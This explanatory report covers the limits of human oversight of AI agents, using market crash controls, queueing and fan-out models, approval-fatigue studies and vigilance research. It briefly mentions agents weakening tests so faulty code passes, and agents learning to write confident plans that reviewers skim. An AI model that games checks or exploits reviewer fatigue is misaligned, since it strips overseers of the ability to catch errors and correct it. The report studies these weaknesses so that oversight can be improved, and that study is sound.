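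Henrichs and colleagues, from the same research group, had much finer timestamps. In 100 heavily traded stocks for each year, they counted 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Of the 2021 events, 444 were in American Airlines stock on 28 January. They attribute that surge to a short squeeze, in which traders who have bet on a fall rush to buy shares back. Without those events, the 2021 total is 1,017, still about twice the 2014 figure.

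Henrichs and colleagues attribute the events mainly to thin liquidity, meaning that there are too few standing orders near the current price. When traders cancel such orders, they leave gaps, and the next order to buy or sell can jump straight across one. The data fit this account in several ways:

- The difference between the best buying and selling prices widened before an event began.
- The largest jumps tended to come with small trading volumes.
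- Most events occurred shortly after the main trading session opened or closed, when cancellations are common.

Henrichs and colleagues conclude that the mix of human and automated traders doesn't matter, because a person's order can jump a gap in the standing orders as easily as a program's. They lacked complete records of standing orders and don't exclude other mechanisms, but their account explains which stocks and times of day are vulnerable, which the all-machine theory does not. Braun and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2008, when Goldman Sachs, whose standing orders left many price levels empty, had 124 events and Apple, whose levels were densely filled, had nine.

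The dispute over causes matters mainly for choosing a remedy, since events of either kind end before a human overseer can intervene. If crowding is to blame, the market needs more varied strategies, and Johnson and colleagues suggest adding traders whose strategies oppose the popular ones. If gaps are to blame, it would be better to prevent trades at prices far from the last one.

A late human response is sometimes harmless. Braun and colleagues found that about a quarter of the events had almost fully reversed after one trade. But in about 30%, the price had recovered by less than a fifth after a hundred trades.

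### Limits, halts and kill functions

Regulators have mostly responded by requiring people to make decisions in advance. The American market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to have controls that block certain orders before they reach an exchange. The blocked orders include those that would take the broker or a customer past a pre-set credit or capital threshold, have an erroneous price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply.

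This rule already applied to Knight in 2012. Knight had assessed its compliance largely by listing its controls and confirming that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Its chief executive then signed a certificate that mistakenly said only that Knight had "processes" to comply. A rule requiring automatic limits therefore depends on people checking that the limits exist and cover the right systems. This check doesn't have to be done quickly, and Knight had many months to do it properly.

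Price bands protect the market when a broker's own controls fail. The American system, called limit up-limit down, sets a range around each stock's average price over the previous few minutes. Trades outside the range can't take place, and if the price stays at its edge, trading in that stock halts for five minutes. The exchanges introduced the system after the 2010 crash, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca rules partly responsible for August ETF rout, SEC says*. Market-wide circuit breakers halt trading in all shares when the whole market falls very far. In proposing halts for single stocks, the CFTC and SEC wanted to give both manual and automated sources of buying and selling time to respond, and five minutes, unlike five seconds, is long enough for a person to do some thinking.

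European law also requires trading firms to have a kill function for cancelling orders in an emergency. Under *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a chapter of the European Union's rules for these firms, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses. It must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order. *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), describes the kill function as essential for managing risk and keeping markets orderly.

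*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (European Commission, 2017) requires trading venues to have their own kill function. They can use it when a firm is technically unable to delete its own orders or when standing orders include erroneous duplicates. Venues must also be able to cancel completed trades if certain of their own systems malfunction. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (European Commission, 2016) treats these powers as part of a series of controls, with checks before an order goes out, alerts during trading, and checks afterwards.

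A kill function shortens only the last step of a human response, because someone usually still has to decide to use it. At Knight, it could have cancelled waiting orders but not the 4 million completed trades, and the router would have kept sending new orders until somebody disconnected it. The requirement to trace each order to its source might have helped more, since Knight's staff were struggling to find out where the positions came from.

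### When the halts themselves cause trouble

On 24 August 2015, American share prices opened sharply lower after falls at home and abroad. The worst disruption was in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares but trade like a single share. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by comparing the two. According to SEC findings reported in InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, safeguards against a sell-off delayed the opening of nearly half the securities that such funds held that morning. Without current prices for much of the basket, traders couldn't easily tell what a fund was worth.

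Fund prices fell steeply, and the price bands began halting trading. Another safeguard had helped trigger these halts by removing information that traders needed. There were 1,278 halts, of which 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products (funds and similar securities), an average of more than three each. The SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, said in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* that some of these products traded far below the value of their holdings.

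The halts weren't the only cause of the volatility. A large fund that tracks Nasdaq shares also swung violently, although all Nasdaq shares opened on time, and about 80% of exchange-traded products had no halt. Many investors had placed orders to sell at any price, according to Financial Advisor. But The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that the SEC study found opening procedures and trading rules had made the volatility worse.

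A similar argument had followed the 2010 crash, when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some falling shares while other exchanges carried on as normal. Critics said this sent orders to places with fewer buyers and drove prices lower, while defenders said it gave buyers time to appear. The CFTC and SEC reported both views in their preliminary findings without settling the question.

Even very small delays may have side effects. *To slow, or not to slow?* (Johnson, 2017) discusses an exchange that sent orders through a 38-mile coil of optical fibre, delaying them by 350 microseconds to reduce the advantage of the fastest firms. Johnson argued that nobody knew how this would affect the market as a whole. He gives an example from half a second of trading in one stock, Suncor, when late price reports arrived in bunches. In his interpretation, programs that relied on these reports reacted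 to each bunch as if it were a sudden burst of activity, and their orders moved the price again a few milliseconds later. One example can't establish how often this happens, but it is a reason to test a delay before assuming it makes trading safer.

### How far the comparison carries to AI agents

The Knight Capital failure is a better comparison for AI agents than the ultrafast price jumps. An agent can delete a folder in under a second, but most of its tasks take minutes or hours. Like Knight's staff, an overseer will therefore often have time to intervene without yet knowing whether to do so.

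In October 2014 the market for American government bonds crashed briefly. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* quotes the official inquiry, which found no "clear, single cause" even though it had data on individual participants' trades. If investigators who have months can't always explain a few minutes of trading, a person watching an unfamiliar agent shouldn't have to explain its behaviour before stopping it.

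Automatic limits are harder to transfer, because they depend on features of trading that most agent work lacks. One is a measurable quantity, such as a price or a position, which a computer can compare with a threshold without understanding why it changed. Operators can set similar limits on some agent actions, such as spending money or deleting files. The vending-machine agent, for example, could have had a rule against selling metal cubes below cost. But such measurements may all look normal when an agent gives a customer bad legal advice or weakens a software test so that faulty code passes.

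Trading also has central venues. The E-mini trades on only one platform, so a single operator could pause all of it. Shares trade on many platforms, which is partly why people argued about the halts in 2010 and the slow-down of one exchange. An AI agent, by contrast, may work through an email provider, a cloud service and a bank within a few minutes, and each sees only part of what it does. The agent's operator can stop it, but can't stop another company's agent that has already begun acting on a message from it.

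Finally, exchanges can sometimes cancel trades. After the 2010 crash, they cancelled those made at prices 60% or more away from the 2:40 level. This doesn't always help, and Knight, for example, still had to bear its loss. Some actions by AI agents can't be undone at all, such as sending a confidential email or deleting a database that has no backup. Others are easier to undo than a trade. Programmers routinely keep earlier versions of their code, so they can discard an agent's changes if nobody has used them yet.

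Stopping an agent is also usually less disruptive than stopping automated trading. A market halt prevents thousands of uninvolved people from trading, and disconnecting Knight's router would have interrupted orders for a noticeable share of the American market. Pausing one agent that is drafting a report delays only the person waiting for the report, so its overseer can stop it on suspicion alone and investigate afterwards.

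## How much work one person can supervise

Even when an overseer can pause an agent with little disruption, how soon they review it depends on how much other work is waiting. Queueing theory, which dates back to early telephone exchanges, applies almost unchanged to a person reviewing AI output.

### Why queues form before the reviewer is fully busy

A reviewer's load is the rate at which items arrive divided by the rate at which she can review them. A reviewer who needs ten minutes per item can review six an hour. If three arrive each hour, her load is 50%.

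It may seem that nothing should have to wait while the load is below 100%. That would be true if items arrived at even intervals and each took exactly ten minutes. When they arrive at random, several sometimes come close together, and she can't save up her earlier idle time to deal with them. If review times also vary randomly, the standard formula is

average wait = load / (capacity − arrivals)

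With three arrivals an hour, this is 0.5 / (6 − 3), which is a sixth of an hour, or ten minutes. The wait then rises steeply:

| Arrivals an hour | Load | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 10 minutes |
| 4.5 | 75% | 30 minutes |
| 5.4 | 90% | 90 minutes |
| 5.7 | 95% | 190 minutes |
| 6.6 | 110% | grows without end |

Going from 3 to 5.4 arrivals an hour gives the reviewer 80% more work but makes the average wait nine times as long. At 6.6 arrivals an hour, the average wait never stabilizes because the backlog grows by 0.6 items an hour, or 24 items every 40-hour week.

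Short waits therefore require a reviewer who is often idle. At half load she has nothing to review for half the day, which looks wasteful to her employer. At 90% load she looks efficient, but an alarming item waits an average of an hour and a half before she opens it.

Agents may make the waits even longer, because many of them can finish at once. In a common approximation for uneven arrivals, the wait is proportional to the average of two measures of variability, one for arrivals and one for review times. Both equal 1 in the random case above. If work arriving in batches raises the arrival measure to 4, the average becomes 2.5, and the 90-minute wait becomes 225 minutes.

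Assistance can help a great deal when a reviewer is near full load. At 5.4 arrivals an hour, a tool that halves the time per item cuts the wait from 90 minutes to about four. But if the agents then double their output, the load returns to 90% and the wait rises to 45 minutes. These figures assume that the reviewer takes the same care over each item however long the queue is, but people under pressure tend to hurry.

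### Supervising several machines at once

Many overseers don't review a stream of finished items. They give an agent a task, leave it to work, and come back when it needs help. Robotics researchers have studied the same arrangement with one person and several robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number of robots that one person can operate at once the fan-out, and their formula for it comes to

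number supervised = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person spends on the machine each time they intervene.

Suppose an agent can work alone for 20 minutes and each intervention takes the overseer five minutes. While one agent works, she can attend to four others, so she can supervise five in total. If a better tool cuts each intervention to two and a half minutes, she can attend to eight others and supervise nine in total.

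This is an upper limit because it assumes that agents need help one at a time. In practice, two may need help at once, and one has to wait. Mary Cummings and other researchers later extended the formula to include waiting. If an agent waits five minutes on average before each five-minute intervention, the formula becomes 20 / 10 + 1, and the overseer can supervise only three agents.

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested the formula with simulated robots that searched for targets among trees and rocks. They gave people more robots than anyone could use and counted how many were active on average. The robots differed in intelligence but all had the same controls, so if the formula was right, the effort needed for each interaction should have come out the same for every type. They concluded that the formula describes much of what happens, but that the real relationships are more complicated.

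Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by giving a robot a random goal and timing how long it made progress by itself. These measurements predicted much longer neglect times than they saw in actual use. People stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and set shorter goals because they didn't trust the robots with small obstacles. Olsen and Wood got better results by timing how long robots stayed active between commands from real users. A claim that an AI agent can work unattended for hours is like their first measurement, so an estimate based on it would probably overstate how many agents a person can supervise.

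Olsen and Wood also divided interaction time into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what it was doing, working out a solution, and entering the command. Entering the command was a minor part, so making that step faster would save little time. Choosing a robot and recalling its task should take longer as the overseer takes on more machines. For example, if an agent can work alone for 80 minutes and needs five minutes of attention, the basic formula allows 17 agents. If each agent in the group also adds 15 seconds to every intervention, the limit falls to about 11.

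Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, used neglect times to predict the performance of whole robot teams, assuming that the robots were largely independent. This assumption is doubtful for agents that edit the same program, since one agent's change can break another's work. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, proposed a model that they report is more accurate than the usual models based on neglect time.

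In practice, fan-out has ranged from one robot for every two or three operators to 12–16 robots for one operator. The formula is therefore better for comparing designs than for deciding how many agents a company should give each employee.

### Longer runs and the share that a person sees

Under the formula, an overseer can supervise more agents by leaving each one alone for longer, but she then sees less of what each agent does. With 20 minutes of neglect and five of interaction, she is present for 20% of each agent's work. If the neglect time rises to 80 minutes, she can supervise 17 agents but is present for only 6% of each one's work.

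The share of each agent's work that an overseer sees is one divided by the fan-out, the number of agents that person supervises. Shortening the interventions raises the fan-out and so lowers the share. Someone overseeing nine agents sees 11% of each one's work.

She could instead catch up by reading a record of what the agent did while she was away. Then each intervention takes longer after a longer run. Suppose that every intervention takes five minutes plus a quarter of the time that the agent spent alone:

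- After 20 minutes alone, an intervention takes 10 minutes, and she can supervise 3 agents.
- After 80 minutes, it takes 25 minutes, and she can supervise 4.2.
- After eight hours, it takes just over two hours, and she can supervise 4.8.

She can supervise at most five agents, however long their runs become. The limit depends on how long she needs to read about each hour of work, so making the agents more independent doesn't change it. Claude Fable 5.2 could write in 44 minutes what takes a person about 14 hours to read. If she read all of its output, she could supervise only one agent, which would be idle about 95% of the time. To supervise more, she has to read less of the record or a shorter account of it.

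Longer runs can also take longer to set up. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that accepts instructions in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take so much effort that the operator ends up worse off.

### When review is the slow step

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, states how much faster a whole job can get when only part of it speeds up. If review takes a share r of the original time and everything else becomes s times as fast, then

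total speed-up = 1 / (r + (1 − r) / s)

A ten-hour project might take eight hours for writing a program and two for reviewing it. If AI makes the writing ten times as fast, the writing takes 48 minutes and the whole project takes 2.8 hours, which is 3.6 times as fast as before. Even if the writing took no time, the two hours of review would remain, so the project can't become more than five times as fast.

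Tools that help with reviewing raise this limit, to tenfold if they cut the review to one hour. But a team can also go faster by reviewing less, and this becomes more tempting as writing gets faster. Skipping the review saves 20% of the time with hand-written code and about 70% in the AI-assisted project.

The law also gives a rough way to interpret productivity claims. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the typical Anthropic engineer merged (added to the shared program) eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If engineers had spent a fifth of their time on review in 2024 and still reviewed at the same pace, an eightfold gain would be impossible. Either review took no more than an eighth of their time in 2024, or people now spend less time reviewing each line.

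### Output and review capacity in 2026

Anthropic's output shows how quickly the amount of work to supervise can grow. In a post on its system for storing code, Anthropic (2026) reports that it merged about 2,500 changes a day on average in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day as of September. The second figure seems to describe the busiest day, because the company's chart, reproduced in Willison (2026), *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, shows about 17,000 a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on 9 September.

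Even the lower figure, 17,000 changes, is nearly seven times the May average of 2,500. At ten minutes per change, a thorough human review would occupy about 52 people full-time for 2,500 changes, 354 for 17,000, and about 630 for the peak day. Many changes are surely trivial and need less than ten minutes, but others need hours.

Machines now do most of this reading, at least in one part of the company. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes the process for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, whose code is stored separately from the collection with 30,000 daily changes. Automated checks examine each change first. A program then rates the change's risk and sets the number of human approvers at zero, one, or two, although changes to some files always need a person. The team wants most changes to involve at most one person, who can be the author.

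The team accepts less human review only if faults don't increase. From June to September, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to undo fell by more than 40%. This is good evidence that moving the reading to machines needn't make the average change worse. But if the number of changes doubled and the share undone fell by 40%, the team would still have undone 20% more changes in total. The measure also covers only faults that somebody noticed, and a subtle security flaw could go unnoticed for years.

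The software company Honeycomb had less favourable results. Its *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that merges on its busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to 74, and that incidents rose roughly in proportion. The average change was about as safe as before, but the people who deal with incidents had more than twice as many to handle.

The search for security flaws is an unusually clear example of a review queue. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic and its partners use the company's models to find flaws in important software. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company found over 29,000 possible flaws in about six months, and that people had reviewed about 6,000 of them. It describes the work as "bottlenecked on our human capacity". The models found about 4,800 possible flaws a month and people reviewed about 1,000, so the load was nearly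 five times capacity. At that pace, reviewing the remaining 23,000 would take almost two years even if the models found nothing more.

A second queue forms among the maintainers, the programmers responsible for repairing each piece of software. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Anthropic's public ledger on 2 November listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers. The analysis behind these numbers, security firm VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), found that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes.

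The ledger probably understates how quickly flaws are fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that it covers only open-source software and omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products. The number of fixes has also risen since, to 629 out of 5,087 flaws on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). And someone has to write, test and release new code for each fix, so slow reading alone doesn't explain a long queue of unfixed flaws.

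Anthropic has responded by letting maintainers skip its human review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes a scheme in which projects can choose to receive reports directly from the model. They get the reports sooner but must do the checking themselves. Poireault reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program cURL, analysed 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no vulnerability. The scheme shifts work from Anthropic to the maintainers, which helps only if they have time to spare.

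Watching work in real time is even less practical with large groups of agents. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). That is nearly 20,000 agent-hours, or about ten working years for someone watching one agent at a time. One person watching for the full 21 hours could have given each agent about 80 seconds.

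### The comparison with managers

Managers are already responsible for far more work than they can read. The head of a hospital doesn't check every prescription, yet few people think hospitals are out of control. If organisations can run this way, perhaps a person overseeing AI agents doesn't need to see much of what they do either.

The comparison shows that a supervisor can get good results while reading only a small share of the work. But managers can rely on several things that an overseer of agents may lack, including time to notice mistakes. A clerk who misunderstands the refund rule might pay out fifty wrong refunds in a week, and somebody may notice before the clerk pays out more the next week. An agent could pay out the same fifty in a minute. This difference is partly the company's choice, because it decides how fast the agent may pay.

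The clerk can also lose her job, which gives her a reason to check her work and ask when she is unsure. A company can replace or retrain an agent, but it can't rely on the threat of dismissal to make the agent careful. The company can instead hold a person responsible for the agent's work. Wang gives the Claude Code team's principle as "You land it, you own it". Whoever merges a change is responsible for it, and so has a reason to review it carefully, but doesn't get any more time to read it.

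When a manager hasn't read a report, the employee who wrote it usually understands it and can explain it. When an agent does the work, there may be nobody who understands it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the Claude Code team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the program. This was often true of large programs before AI, but each part generally had a human author who had once understood it.

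Employees also make different mistakes from one another, so a colleague often catches what the first person missed, but copies of one model may all miss the same thing. *Claude Reviewing Claude*, by the developer paddo (2026), reports tests in which one Claude model failed the same two tests on a programming task in all four attempts, while a Google model passed them every time. In paddo's own work, models from other companies reviewed changes that Claude had already reviewed, and 29 of the 51 reviews found a serious bug.

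These numbers are rough. The serious bugs were in only about ten changes, and one large change accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews. Some bugs may have entered the code after Claude's review. A second review by Claude might also have caught some of the bugs, but paddo's log doesn't include that comparison. Still, the repeated failures suggest that ten copies of a model provide much less protection than ten people would.

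A mistake that every copy of an agent makes constantly is easier for an overseer to catch than one person's mistake. If every copy misreads the refund rule in the same way, she will discover the problem in the first few refunds she checks, whereas she could easily miss one careless clerk in a department of a hundred. But a mistake that appears only in rare circumstances can stay hidden, and when those circumstances arise, every copy may make it at once.

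Managers answer for work they haven't read, but that doesn't show that they oversee it or would notice if it went wrong. Knight Capital's chief executive signed a certificate about the firm's trading controls, yet the firm had no automatic limit that could stop the faulty router.

### What hiring more reviewers would achieve

Hiring greatly reduces waiting times when a team is slightly overloaded. With one reviewer and 5.4 arrivals an hour, items wait an average of 90 minutes. If a second person of equal speed works from the same queue, the average wait falls to about two and a half minutes. At 6.6 arrivals an hour, one person's backlog grows without end, but with two people the average wait is about four minutes.

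Adding reviewers is much less effective against rapid growth. Between May and early September, Anthropic's merged changes doubled about every six weeks. Doubling the number of reviewers would have offset about six weeks of growth, which is probably less time than a company needs to recruit people and teach them an unfamiliar program. The cost also rises in proportion to the output. At an assumed $100 an hour, the 354 people needed to review 17,000 changes would cost about $283,000 a day.

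Suitable reviewers can be scarce as well. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026), a study of 261 code collections, found that one person gives 40% of the approvals in a typical collection, and that 47% more code passes through the busiest reviewer than in 2022. Reviewsaur sells code review tools, so it has an interest in finding a problem, but the pattern is plausible. The person who knows a program best tends to get the difficult changes, and a newcomer can't take these over until they know it too. For the same reason, strangers can't easily relieve the maintainers in the Glasswing queue.

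When more people divide the work, each also sees less of the whole. An agent might add an administrator account in one change and remove the logging of administrators' actions in another. A reviewer who saw both changes could notice that they are dangerous together, but two reviewers who saw one each might approve them because each seemed reasonable. The reviewers can prevent this by discussing what they have seen, but the discussion takes some of the time the extra person was hired to provide.

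Hiring more reviewers shortens the wait before a review begins, but does little to reduce reaction time once someone has opened the item. The reviewer in the example would still need ten minutes per item however many colleagues they had, and an agent that was still running could do further damage in that time.

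## What happens to human judgement when approvals pile up

An overloaded reviewer can shorten her queue by looking less closely, which reduces delay but worsens her judgement. If 6.6 items arrive each hour and she cuts her time per item from ten minutes to five, her backlog stops growing and the average wait falls to about six minutes. Her manager sees that she is keeping up, but doesn't see the faults she now misses.

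Approval prompts, in which an agent asks permission to take a single action such as running a command, are especially easy to rush through. Judging the action might take minutes, but approving it takes one click, and the agent waits until the user responds. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

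### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a direct test. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

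Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. The blocking rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, Claude Code's automated checker. The checker blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and did equally well in long and short sessions.

Testers approved 800 commands that the checker blocked, and they blocked only six of the 116 that it let through. Adding their reviews to the checker's would have raised the share caught from 89% to just 89.6%. If testers had caught those 116 commands at the same rate as the rest, they would have blocked about 16, so the commands that the checker missed were probably harder for people too.

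Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making the checker the default, so it has an interest in the comparison. The testers were not working on their own code and would have lost nothing if a command had wiped the test environment. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who click fastest reach their fiftieth prompt soonest. The checker also let 11% of the dangerous commands through, as Willison points out, and missed 17% of 52 real actions in an earlier test.

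Real users are probably more careful than the testers. But even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still approve well over half.

### What a 97% approval rate means

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because most commands are safe. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. It matters more whether the few rejected commands include the dangerous ones, but we can't tell that from an approval rate.

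Many users avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents' file handling, examined 290 reports and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 reports the agent had acted under automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

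Developers who carefully review the code an agent writes don't necessarily review its actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference is small enough to be chance.

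Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents weren't more careful either. Among them, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, an adjustment needed because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions. The figures are self-reported, so they don't measure how many dangerous actions people let through.

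*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) combined interviews with a survey and found that people gave up reviewing because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. It warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or hurry rather than growing trust, so a company could be wrong to treat a thousand approvals as a sign that users trust its agent.

People do better under easier conditions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Participants who had to approve actions one at a time blocked 59.6% of those seven. Their task was easier because the descriptions were in plain language, the session was short, and more than a third of the actions were unrequested. Some approvals may not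 have been mistakes, since many people would welcome an unrequested call to confirm a flight.

People who got fewer prompts were not more careful in this experiment. Another group first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, which reduced the prompts from 18 to about 11. They mostly chose "ask". When the assistant asked about an action they hadn't requested, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for people who were asked about every action. The comparison is imperfect because Yan added some participants to the rules group without random assignment, and that group only saw the actions they had chosen to be asked about. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people will pay closer attention if they get fewer prompts.

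### Attention fades within half an hour

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in small, regular steps. Occasionally it made a double step, and they had to press a key. The task lasted two hours, but the share of double steps they noticed had already dropped by about ten percentage points after the first half hour.

Bainbridge (1983), citing Mackworth, wrote in *Ironies of Automation* that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. An overseer watching an agent's log scroll past has a similar task.

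Approval prompts stay on the screen until the user responds, unlike the signals in vigilance experiments, which soon disappear. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction between vigilance experiments and medical screening, where the image remains. A user whose attention lapses can still recover before clicking, but wandering attention matters even when people control the pace. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that were present either 10% or 50% of the time. They attribute most misses of the rarer targets to mind wandering.

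### Rare dangers are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner varied how often a target appeared in a visual search task. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

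Experts also tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, secretly added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. About 1% of the cases the radiologists read had cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the 14 radiologists later read all 100 added cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, but the radiologists did worse in the clinic, where they believed real patients depended on them.

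The radiologists' eyesight was no worse in the clinic. A person looking for danger needs some threshold of suspicion above which they raise the alarm, and when danger is rare they set it higher. Suppose that safe items look suspicious to degree 0 on average and dangerous ones to degree 2, both with a standard deviation of 1:

| Threshold for raising the alarm | Dangerous items missed | Safe items flagged |
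|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 7% |

The person can tell dangerous items from safe ones equally well in both rows, but misses nearly twice as many dangerous ones in the second. If 100 of 10,000 items are dangerous, raising the threshold cuts total mistakes from about 1,590 to about 690. It is the wrong choice only if a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as it does with cancer or a deleted database.

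In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that the rarity of targets had a large effect on people's threshold for reporting one, but no reliable effect on their ability to tell targets from other items. Small studies tended to report larger effects, so the average may be exaggerated.

They also found a larger shift when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. Users of agents get similar feedback when they approve a command and the work continues without harm, which teaches them that approving is safe. Dangerous commands may also be much rarer than one in a hundred. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study in which players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the items that appeared more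 than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15%.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, whose work is described in Knowledge at Wharton, argue that as AI errors become rarer, it costs companies more to motivate people to keep looking for them. But a more reliable agent can still be safer overall. If its error rate falls from 10% to 1% and the reviewer's miss rate rises from 16% to 30%, the errors that get through fall from 160 to 30 per 10,000 items. The improvement comes from the agent, as the reviewer now catches 70 errors instead of 840 and misses a larger share.

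### Complacency when there is other work to do

Overseers also check a reliable machine less when they have something else to do. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people using a flight simulator had to keep a target centred and manage fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The system sometimes failed to report a fault. People noticed about a third of these failures when the system's reliability stayed constant, compared with about four fifths when it varied. People who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all the failures.

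In a 2010 review of this research, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't cure it. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system perormance* (2014) cites another experiment as evidence that fully automating a task leaves people with an extra monitoring task.

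Developers often use agents so that they can do something else in the meantime. Someone supervising five agents is working under the conditions where complacency is most likely, because each agent's prompt interrupts work on another. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 58% of developers found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents. The fan-out formula includes the time this switching takes but not the mistakes it causes.

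### Whether overseeing wears down the overseer

Lisanne Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London who studied industrial plants. The central irony she identified is that engineers automate what they know how to and leave the operator the rest of the job, including taking over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires more skill than normal operation, but the operator now gets less practice.

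An operator who steps in also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who suddenly has to respond to an alarm can't prepare this way.

Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) described checking a computer's decisions as an "impossible task" in some cases. If a company installs a computer because it decides faster and better than people, an operator can't check in real time that it is deciding correctly, and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. Requiring operators to keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and it is even easier to click "approve" without noticing what is being approved.

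In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply this argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who leave work to an agent practise it less, become worse at judging it, and approve more. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the agent may learn to write confident plans that are easy to skim.

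The evidence for long-term damage is weaker than for lapses within a session. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers who say they have lost touch with their code, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with language models. Neither measures whether overseers catch fewer errors after months of supervising agents. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study happened within single sessions, and a night's sleep might reverse it, but rest can't restore a skill that someone has stopped practising.

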